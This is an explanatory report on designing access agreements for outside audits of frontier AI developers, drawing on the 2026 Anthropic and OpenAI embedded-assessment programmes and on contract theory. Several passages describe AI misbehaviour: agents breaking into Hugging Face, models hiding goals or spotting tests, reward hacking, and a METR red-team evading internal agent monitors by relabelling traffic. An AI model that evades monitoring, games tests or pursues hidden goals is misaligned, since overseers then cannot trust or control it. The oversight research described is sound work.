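# Contract design for third-party access to AI models for audit

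## Who signs an audit access agreement and what it must settle

An AI audit is an examination of an artificial intelligence company's models, and of how the company manages their risks, by people who do not work for it. Anyone can test a released chatbot by typing questions into it, but the company keeps much of the more revealing evidence private, including unreleased models, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, training records, incident logs, and what staff know about recent problems. Outsiders need the company's permission to see that evidence. The company normally gives permission in an access agreement, a contract that sets what they may see and do, for how long, and what they may publish.

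People use the word "audit" loosely, and companies and their outside reviewers more often speak of evaluations or assessments. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for rigorous outside checking of a company's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Auditing in that sense did not yet exist when they wrote in January 2026, though they counted one 2025 review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

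### The parties

The developer and the auditor sign the agreement. The developer is the company that builds the model and grants access to it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The auditor is an outside body that examines the developer's models or practices. Some auditors are government institutes, and others are small specialist organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and what threats they pose; Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models; and Transluce, which often works with a model's internal computations.

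A much larger group relies on the audit's result without signing the agreement: customers deciding whether to build on a model, investors, insurers, regulators and the general public. They rarely see the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that each developer currently negotiates confidential terms with each auditor separately, so an outsider may read a reassuring conclusion without knowing what the auditor had access to. Buck, a safety researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, uses "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, to describe drawing a public conclusion from private evidence while keeping the commercially sensitive facts confidential.

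An audit can help a developer by catching a flaw before it causes an incident, reassuring corporate and government buyers, and perhaps providing evidence in court that the company took reasonable care. It also exposes secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried in the autumn of 2026 that auditors working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the auditors work and barring an auditor from working at two companies at the same time. The auditor wants deep access, freedom to publish, and access to next year's model. The public wants to know the bad findings as well as the good ones. These interests conflict when a detail that matters for judging a model's risk is also a trade secret.

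Developers choose who examines their models and control the access, while the people who rely on the report take no part in the audit. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, either direct payment or help with the cost of using the models. Some decline it, and no payment depends on the findings. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its assessors publish, and one contract excerpt it released lists the agreement's terms among the information an assessor must keep confidential.

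Brundage and colleagues warn that inspection can decline into rubber-stamping when the inspected company pays for it. Their example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. They do not recommend another payer, such as insurers or a fund run by a regulator, because evidence on the alternatives is scarce. A different payer would not fully solve the problem, since even an auditor that takes no money needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

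Anthropic has compared its auditors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The weak point is that bank examiners have a legal right to enter and the bank cannot pick different ones, while AI auditors generally get access because the developer agreed to it.

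### Arrangements from 2023 to 2026

The earliest arrangements date from 2023, when OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later separated, try out early versions of GPT-4, and Anthropic ran a similar pilot with Claude. METR has since said that it should not be regarded as having audited either model. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering the findings before the models were released.

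The testers' access was also too limited. They could not fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further on chosen examples to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. They never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that reliably judging the released model's riskier abilities would require both fine-tuning and access to that version.

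Governments came next. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would receive major new models both before and after their public release. It would also advise the companies on making the models safer, SC Media added. Britain's equivalent had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of its launch that June and shared the results with the Americans. A public body had taken the auditor's place, yet the developer's consent still held the arrangement up: a year later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) still described the agreements as voluntary. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American institute's later name.)

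During 2025, outside reviewers began to examine companies' reasoning about their models as well as the models themselves. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. This depth of access was unusual, as most outside testers at the time used the same interface as paying customers. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days.

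METR then tried the exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers this one-month pilot, which examined the danger that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their makers' wishes. The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

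On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (The Tribune, *Must slow the pace down*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged the same (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). An audit in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's is usually called an embedded assessment.

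Anthropic admitted a METR team in October, and OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in November. Several safety researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

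The dispute shows that a phrase like "employee-like access" settles little. Somebody still has to decide which models and records the access covers, how many weeks it lasts, which employees may talk to the auditor, who may cut passages from the report, and what happens if circumstances change halfway through. An access agreement consists of those decisions, and the parties cannot make all of them in advance.

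### Why the agreement has gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some situations without a specific rule. Suppose the seller in the house sale gives the surveyor access to the whole house on Tuesday. On Wednesday a storm tears off half the roof, and their agreement has no rule for a return visit.

What an access agreement governs keeps changing after the parties sign it. Developers alter their models, sometimes in the middle of a test, and Brundage and colleagues note that such an update can invalidate results the auditor already has. Incidents also happen without warning. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they began with two days on site and ended with six, after two further invitations.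 An agreement drafted that spring could have provided for incidents in general, but could hardly have specified how many days this one would need.

Audit methods also change. In 2025 testers from CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first judged them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A contract limited to tests already known would not have covered this one. Parties sometimes deliberately leave part of the scope open. The November terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* include a second METR assessment that the two sides had agreed to only preliminarily and whose scope they had not yet settled.

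Writing contract terms costs money even for situations the parties can foresee. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a principal who pays an agent to act, where the agent knows something about itself that the principal does not. Front-end costs arise before the agent acts, from foreseeing contingencies, deciding what each side should owe in each of them, and drafting the language. Back-end costs arise afterwards, when somebody has to prove what happened. Any front-end cost, however small, makes the best contract coarse, meaning that it sorts the agent's possible actions into a finite number of bands and treats all actions within a band alike. Back-end costs do not have this effect by themselves, even when they are large.

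As a band of width *t* gets narrower, the benefit of splitting it shrinks in proportion to *t*³, while the drafting cost shrinks only in proportion to *t*². Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 4*t*³ and the cost is *t*². Splitting a band of width 1/2 then has a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.25, so the principal splits it. At width 1/4, the benefit and the cost are both 0.0625. Below that width, the cost exceeds the benefit, so the principal stops drafting finer distinctions.

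Corrao and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of bands that does not rise with the stakes, which would help explain why billion-dollar contracts still use phrases like "reasonable care". If the result carries over to AI, a grave risk will not by itself produce a detailed access agreement. Applying this result, or any general contract theory, to AI audits is an inference, because there appears to be no formal model of audit access agreements. The fit is also imperfect because in the model the party that wants the performance designs the contract, whereas an AI developer, whose performance is in question, has much of the say over the terms.

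### What the parties can see, and what they can prove

A gap in a contract does less harm if a court can fill it sensibly, and that depends on what the court can find out. Something is observable if both parties know it, and verifiable if one of them can prove it to a court or another outside enforcer. Suppose a house seller hurries a surveyor through the cellar. Both know it happened, but a month later no judge could establish that the visit was too quick, even though its date would be easy to prove.

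Corrao and colleagues define verifiability precisely: the agent counts as innocent until the principal produces evidence that the promised action could not have generated. In another invented example, a developer promises all of June's incident logs and hands over 800 files. If the files are not numbered, 800 may be all there were, and the auditor cannot prove that any are missing. If their serial numbers run from 1 to 1,000 with gaps, full delivery could not have produced that set, and the auditor can show a breach. Whether the promise can be enforced therefore depends on the contract's record-keeping clause.

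Auditors often face hidden information, which is something one party knows and the other does not, usually from before they sign. For example, a developer may know which of its training runs went badly. Buck points out that if auditors fill the gaps with their best guess, a developer that is doing worse than outsiders suppose gains by keeping quiet, but if they mark developers down for not disclosing, their ratings lose credibility. The scorecard AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security partly because Google disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind trusted the scorecard less as a result.

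Hidden effort is work, or the lack of it, that takes place after signing and that the other party cannot observe, so the contract cannot specify it. If a surveyor asks for old repair bills and the seller reports finding none, the surveyor cannot tell how hard the seller looked. An audit depends heavily on cooperation effort, the developer's work to give the auditor complete evidence, working tools and informed staff. Looking for awkward records takes engineers away from products, so a developer has a reason to look less hard even if it bears the auditor no ill will.

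Shading can look much the same as hidden effort from outside, but it has a different cause. A party that shades does what the contract literally requires but withholds further cooperation, because it feels that it received less than the best outcome the contract allowed. Economists call this feeling aggrievement. Suppose the agreement lets the surveyor bring a photographer, but the seller had assumed that none would come. When the photographer arrives, the annoyed seller answers every later question with only a yes or no. This saves the seller nothing and is done in retaliation, whereas hidden effort is self-interested. A seller who felt fairly treated would have talked freely.

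Better measurement, or a reward tied to results, can reduce slacking, but does little about a grievance, which begins with what the terms led each side to expect. An auditor who waits a week for an engineer's reply will often not know whether slacking or a grievance caused the delay.

### Reopening the terms

When a gap shows up in the contract, the parties can agree to change the terms after signing. For example, the seller and the surveyor might agree on a second visit once the storm has passed, which benefits them both. The extra days at OpenAI in 2026 were a similarly benign change, although the company offered them by invitation and could have stopped at two days.

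Hold-up occurs when one side waits until the other depends on it and then uses that dependence to reopen the terms. For example, a house seller might wait until the surveyor has turned away other work and finished the ground floor, then refuse access to the upstairs unless the paragraph about damp is removed. An AI auditor can be similarly exposed, because months spent learning one company's internal systems are of little use at another. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors who need future access may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would endanger it. This pressure can arise even if the developer makes no threat.

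A developer can also depend on its auditor. If it has told customers and regulators about an embedded audit team, the team's public departure would embarrass the developer, which gives the auditor some leverage.

In the standard theory, a party that expects hold-up invests less from the start in whatever would make it dependent on the other party. An auditor would build fewer tools for one developer's systems and learn less about how the developer's staff work, so its audit would be shallower even if the developer never abused its position.

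## What current agreements let auditors see

An auditor is less vulnerable to hold-up if its contract already guarantees access to the evidence it will need. The parties can fix that access in advance with a rigid clause, such as one that grants access to a named model for a set number of days, or use a flexible clause that lets them settle the amount or kind of access later, within limits.

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that mix listing what is off limits with listing what is available, but from different starting points. Anthropic described METR's access as roughly that of its own risk staff, minus a few exclusions, while OpenAI listed what each auditor would receive. The difference matters most for evidence that nobody thought of when signing. An auditor can reasonably expect to see such evidence if the agreement lists what is off limits, but has to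 ask for it if the agreement lists what is available.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluation partner on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment, or whether they pursue the aims their makers intended. From inside the company, evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see.

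CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic was developing by mid-October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrowly scoped investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third get employee-like access. Publication rights are also broader above the first tier.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, which is the design of the neural network.

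SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing one chapter of the August report, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access when the review ends. This lets Anthropic learn whether an evaluator is competent and discreet before trusting it with more. The evaluator has no right to further access, and the prospect of getting it could encourage careful work but could also make the evaluator reluctant to displease Anthropic.

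Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets outside evaluators see that material on the public's behalf and then share evidence and conclusions about the risks. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

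### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access according to "what each evaluation needs". Assessors may receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Each engagement begins with an agreed scope, and the four scopes differ considerably.

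Apollo has the longest stay that the parties have announced. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. The terms that thezvi quotes divide the work into four claims to check:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
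- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo can see relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and get results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says this access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

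METR's assignment is limited to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR may sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training and testing, and the logs of systems that watch for misbehaviour. Within that run, it sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment.

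Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their development. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

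Under the Transluce agreement, Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details.

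Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internal workings of models to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some. This looked a lot like contract work to thezvi. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will probably be less useful to the public as an outside check.

### The access clauses one by one

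An access agreement has to settle at least nine matters. The table gives a rigid and a flexible wording for each, with all wordings and numbers invented for illustration.

| Clause | Rigid wording | Flexible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | Model A, and its checkpoints of 1 May and 1 June | Any model in internal use that the auditor requests, up to four at a time |
| Internals | Prompts and answers only | Internal computations too, if the auditor shows why answers are not enough |
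| Training data | 200 training tasks, drawn at random | Further samples as the auditor reasonably needs, but never the full set |
| Documents | The twelve documents in the annex | Any record that the developer's risk team uses for the same question |
| Staff | One hour with each of eight named employees | Any employee willing to talk, after notice to the developer |
| Compute | $200,000 of model usage | Enough usage to finish the agreed tests, up to $600,000 |
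| Duration | Six weeks | Until the auditor has answered the agreed questions, but at most four months |
| Timing | Every March and September | Within ten days of any serious incident |
| Security rules | Work only in Room 4, on the developer's laptops | Any arrangement that the developer's security team accepts |

The model clause matters because a finished model may no longer show a problem that was visible during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the policy research organisation GovAI, gives the example of OpenAI's o3. During one stage of its training, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own goal can also increase during training and then vanish from its written reasoning, even though the tendency remains. An auditor with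 access to only the finished model could miss these signs. Checkpoints are fairly easy to share, because a developer can offer them through the same interface as its released models while training continues.

With black-box access, an auditor can send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, it can also inspect the model's internal computations and sometimes alter them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues for white-box access because a deceptive model might recognise a test, behave well during it and act differently after release. If the model does not write down that it suspects a test, an auditor has to look for signs of this in the model's internal computations. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire has the stated job of doing this.

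Training data now includes environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A badly designed environment can reward cheating, and the model may then cheat in other settings. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic screens its environments but has not measured how well the screening works, and that it says it missed some problematic ones before training. Developers guard this material closely, but a random sample reveals much less than the full collection, which holds most of the commercial value. METR wants broader access, and said in October that independent experimenters should ideally have the same codebase access as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones.

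Documents such as incident logs and board minutes let an auditor check a developer's claims against its records. A developer has a legal reason to hesitate to share them, since a court may be able to compel disclosure of a document once an outsider has it. Lawyers also have to spend time removing personal data and material outside the audit's scope.

Employees know things that nobody has written down, and an auditor can compare what they say with the official account. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help an outsider find blind spots. Access to staff also carries risks for the developer, since an employee may reveal unrelated secrets or raise a worry that management has never heard. Some staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the auditor cannot observe.

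OpenAI manages those risks for the Apollo pilot with a list of approved employees, and Apollo can suggest additions. If someone not on the list approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, which a pre-approved list makes hard to arrange.

Computing power can limit an audit as much as secrecy does. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyze about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries in their review of the Hugging Face breach. A small nonprofit that couldn't afford such analysis would gain little from the right to read everything.

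The length of an audit is hard to choose well at the start, because the auditor does not yet know the systems. Charnock and colleagues compare three options:

- A fixed period makes staffing and supervision easy to plan, which may make developers readier to agree. But the audit may end with questions open, and the deadline may put auditors off pursuing something unexpected.
- A flexible period runs until the auditor meets agreed completion criteria, such as finishing a set of tests. The parties may then dispute whether the evidence is sufficient, so a maximum length helps.
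- A continuous presence avoids the gaps between audits, in which a developer may change its models or monitoring and make earlier findings obsolete.

A developer can host audits whenever it likes, on a schedule, or after particular events, or it can let the auditor arrive unannounced. An unannounced visit gives the developer no time to fix or hide problems, but it means keeping staff and working space ready.

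Security rules cover devices, rooms, supervision and the vetting of auditors. Each Transluce staff member needs OpenAI's approval beforehand, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo's team must work on OpenAI's equipment. Such rules restrict auditors, but they can also make a developer willing to show more. A company that would never send its training environments to a nonprofit's servers might let a few auditors look at them on its own laptops.

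### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman had pledged employee-like access in September, so critics compared OpenAI's November terms with what an employee sees. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four assessors could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. That fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

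Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The researchers have firsthand knowledge of the arrangements, but they are also in a dispute with OpenAI, which reportedly fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration.

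thezvi raised a different objection, which is that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. More models or more weeks would not help with that unless the scope changed too.

One reason OpenAI has given for agreeing the scope first is the lack of standards for embedded evaluations. According to Reuters, the company also said in September that companies and assessors should settle scope and access before testing begins, with protection for sensitive information. OpenAI's November announcement describes balancing deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. A narrow first phase is also a sensible way to test new procedures. These reasons support starting small, but they do not explain why Altman promised more.

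The disagreement sharpened in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating Apollo's whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that evaluators had access to transcripts, monitors, staff and the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

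Neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Their accounts are compatible, since the largest run may contain an enormous amount of evidence and still be only one stage in the training of one model. How much that limits Apollo depends on the claim it is checking. Records of a training run are direct evidence of whether training rewarded subversion, but much weaker evidence of whether other models have attempted it during months of internal use. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. However, Apollo's work has two stages and Chen was describing initial access, so later access may cover more.

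### GovAI's default rule

Charnock and colleagues published their proposal in September 2026, before most of these terms were public. Under it, an auditor would start with the same access as a comparable employee, either someone who carries out similar risk assessments or a senior alignment researcher. The auditor could ask for more, and the developer would have to agree or give the auditor a specific reason for refusing.

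Under the Transluce agreement, OpenAI decides each request and Transluce can publish the outcome. OpenAI may refuse without meeting any particular standard, and the public report is the main deterrent. GovAI's rule would put the burden on the developer earlier, when it refuses a request. This would leave less to bargain over during the audit and so reduce the scope for hold-up, although that is an inference from contract theory.

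An auditor's access stays current more easily if the contract ties it to an employee's access instead of a list. If the developer builds a new monitoring system and gives its risk team access, the auditor gets access too, without an amendment. Anthropic's terms for METR already use a similar standard.

A developer that tells its own risk staff little could comply with the rule while showing an auditor equally little. An auditor may also struggle to prove what a comparable employee can see, unless the agreement lets the auditor inspect the permission records. The requirement to give a "specific reason" for refusing access is easy to meet if a developer can cite security or intellectual property every time. The parties could agree beforehand on which reasons count, and have disputed refusals reviewed by someone other than the manager who made them.

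Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, which terms apply, what to disclose, and who the auditor can go to with serious concerns. They want audits to begin with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. They prefer continuous assessments. Where those are not yet feasible, they accept repeated reviews of flexible length, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

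A simpler scheme sorts access into levels. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for their models and speaks of "appropriate" access, but it does not spell out what that means. Charnock and a partly different group of co-authors addressed the gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), with three proposed levels:

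- Access Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model.
- Access Level 2 combines grey-box access, which is a partial view of the model's workings, with substantial information.
- Access Level 3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

They suggest that these levels correspond to the different standards of access in the code. Shared labels would help a reader judge a report, because "no sign of deception" is a weaker finding at Level 1 than at Level 3. But the 2026 agreements do not fit the levels neatly. Transluce can read unedited reasoning and internal safety documents, which suggests a high level, but it has access to only a handful of models for six weeks. A single number would not show that combination, so a report would still need to list the terms.

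### What deeper access finds

The clearest example of what inside access can find is METR's first embedded pilot, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. One monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researcher could evade it by changing a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic. The researcher also found a bug that left some subordinate agents unmonitored. Basic tricks for getting past the monitors proved "extremely effective and robust". METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

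The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these faults an outsider would have found with less access. An auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025 comes closer to a controlled test. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using methods that included probing the model's behaviour, examining its internal computations and searching its training data. The team that failed could only send prompts and read answers, with no access to the training data or the model's internals.

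Because the losing team lacked both, the game does not show which mattered more. Four teams and one model are also a small sample. Still, the game suggests that skilled people with black-box access can miss a flaw that equally motivated people with deeper access will find.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had many records but could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data. With six days on site, they gave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A longer stay would have let people check more of it, but the investigators still could not have tested how the model behaved under different instructions, because that requires running it.

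Deep access does not guarantee a correct audit result. Anthropic built a model, Hacker-Opus, that cheats to get rewards in training. The model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but the company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, even though the company had full access to the model. Auditors also need good methods, which a contract cannot supply.

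### Which kinds of access can replace each other

Economists call two resources substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is useful mainly together with the other. The distinction helps in negotiating access because parties can trade one substitute for another. Applying it to AI audits is an inference, since nobody appears to have estimated these trade-offs for the 2026 agreements.

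An auditor can partly make up for a shorter visit by sending more people. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit needs 60 person-days of work. Vetting each auditor costs the developer $5,000, and supervising the room costs $2,000 a day however many people are in it. Two auditors working for 30 days cost the developer $70,000, and six auditors working for 10 days cost it $50,000. If the auditor has no preference between the two teams, the developer could spend half of the $20,000 saving from the larger team on extra computing for the auditor, and both would be better off.

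Some other compromises protect the developer's secrets. A developer that refuses to hand over all of its training environments may agree to share a random sample. One that will not share its checkpoints can run the auditor's tests on them itself, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for early pilots, though the auditor must then trust the developer to run them properly. A developer can also let auditors see sensitive systems on site under supervision instead of barring them. In each case the auditor gets evidence it would otherwise not get, but the evidence is somewhat weaker or less convenient to obtain.

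When two resources are complements, a developer has much less room to make up for withdrawing one by adding more of the other. In an invented model, let *x* be the amount of one resource and *y* the amount of another, with five units of each in the original agreement. If they are perfect substitutes, the audit is worth *x* + *y*, or 10, and a developer that withdraws all of *y* can make up for this by adding five units of *x*. If they are perfect complements, the audit is worth the smaller of *x* and *y*, or 5, and without *y* it is worth nothing, however much *x* the developer adds.

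Access to substitute evidence affects hold-up as well as price. A developer gains less leverage by refusing a request if the auditor can switch to another source of evidence. If one item is indispensable, whoever controls it can reopen the whole deal. An auditor therefore has most reason to insist on a firm promise of access to irreplaceable evidence before it signs.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor checking whether employees follow an incident procedure can learn something from either incident logs or interviews, but needs both to discover any disagreement between them. To answer Apollo's question about internal use, an auditor needs the record of what models did in internal use, which four extra months with the largest training run would not provide.

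## Effort the auditor cannot observe

An agreement can entitle an auditor to every record of what a developer's models did in internal use, and the auditor may still receive only some of them. Someone at the developer has to locate the records, write a search that catches the relevant ones and explain confusing entries. The auditor sees little of this work, and even less of the earlier work that made the models safe or unsafe. Economists have studied similar problems between employers and employees since the 1970s, but applying their results to AI audits is an inference.

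### The basic model

The standard version of the problem comes from *Moral hazard and observability* by Bengt Holmström (1979). A principal hires an agent, who chooses how hard to work. The result depends on both effort and luck, and the principal sees the result but not the effort. One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down.

If the owner could see the repairman's effort, the contract could specify the right amount and penalize anything less, and the owner would bear the risk of bad luck. Because the owner sees only when the machine breaks, pay has to depend on breakdowns, which are partly luck. A repairman who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it, so the owner settles for weaker incentives. In Holmström's numerical example, the repairman puts in half as much effort as he would if the owner could observe it, and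 the machine runs for half as long on average.

Holmström also proved that any information about the agent's effort beyond what the result reveals, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. A record of the repairman's hours would help, even though he might spend some of them idle.

A good argument for audits is that they give the public a more direct, though noisy, signal of a developer's safety work than incidents do. Without audits, the public judges that work mainly by incidents, and a careless developer may go years without a serious one.

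Holmström's model fits AI audits only loosely. An auditor does not pay the developer, so any reward or punishment has to come from customers, investors and regulators who read the report. The developer can also affect the extra signal by deciding what the auditor receives, whereas Holmström's agent can affect it only by working more or less hard.

### Work moves to what the auditor inspects

Holmström later extended his theory to agents with several tasks, as he recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The main paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill students on the tested material and neglect curiosity and writing. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave her geography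 classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

In the model, an agent divides attention among tasks, and the cost to the agent depends on the total, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well.

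Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some check training runs, which an auditor will inspect, and the others work on the security of internal AI agents, which the auditor will not inspect. The safety of each area equals the square root of the number of engineers working on it. Without an audit, the developer cares equally about both areas and assigns five engineers to each, for total safety of 4.47. If the audit makes the developer care twice as much about training runs, it assigns eight engineers to them and two to security, and total safety falls to 4.24.

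The audit works better if it also leads the developer to spend more on safety. With twelve engineers in the same proportions, total safety is 4.65, higher than before the audit. A narrow audit is therefore most likely to do harm when the safety budget is fixed.

Some companies have gone beyond shifting effort and built products that behave well only under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emissions mode. Some smartphones speed up during common benchmarks. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after a software update that took effect months later. These cases show that companies can be tempted to do this, but not how often they do.

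The agreements of autumn 2026 create a milder version of the same incentive. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so OpenAI has more reason to be careful with that run than with others. There is no public evidence that it has moved staff to that run. The effect would be small if most safety work is done in code that all runs share, because a fix made to satisfy the auditor would then improve every run.

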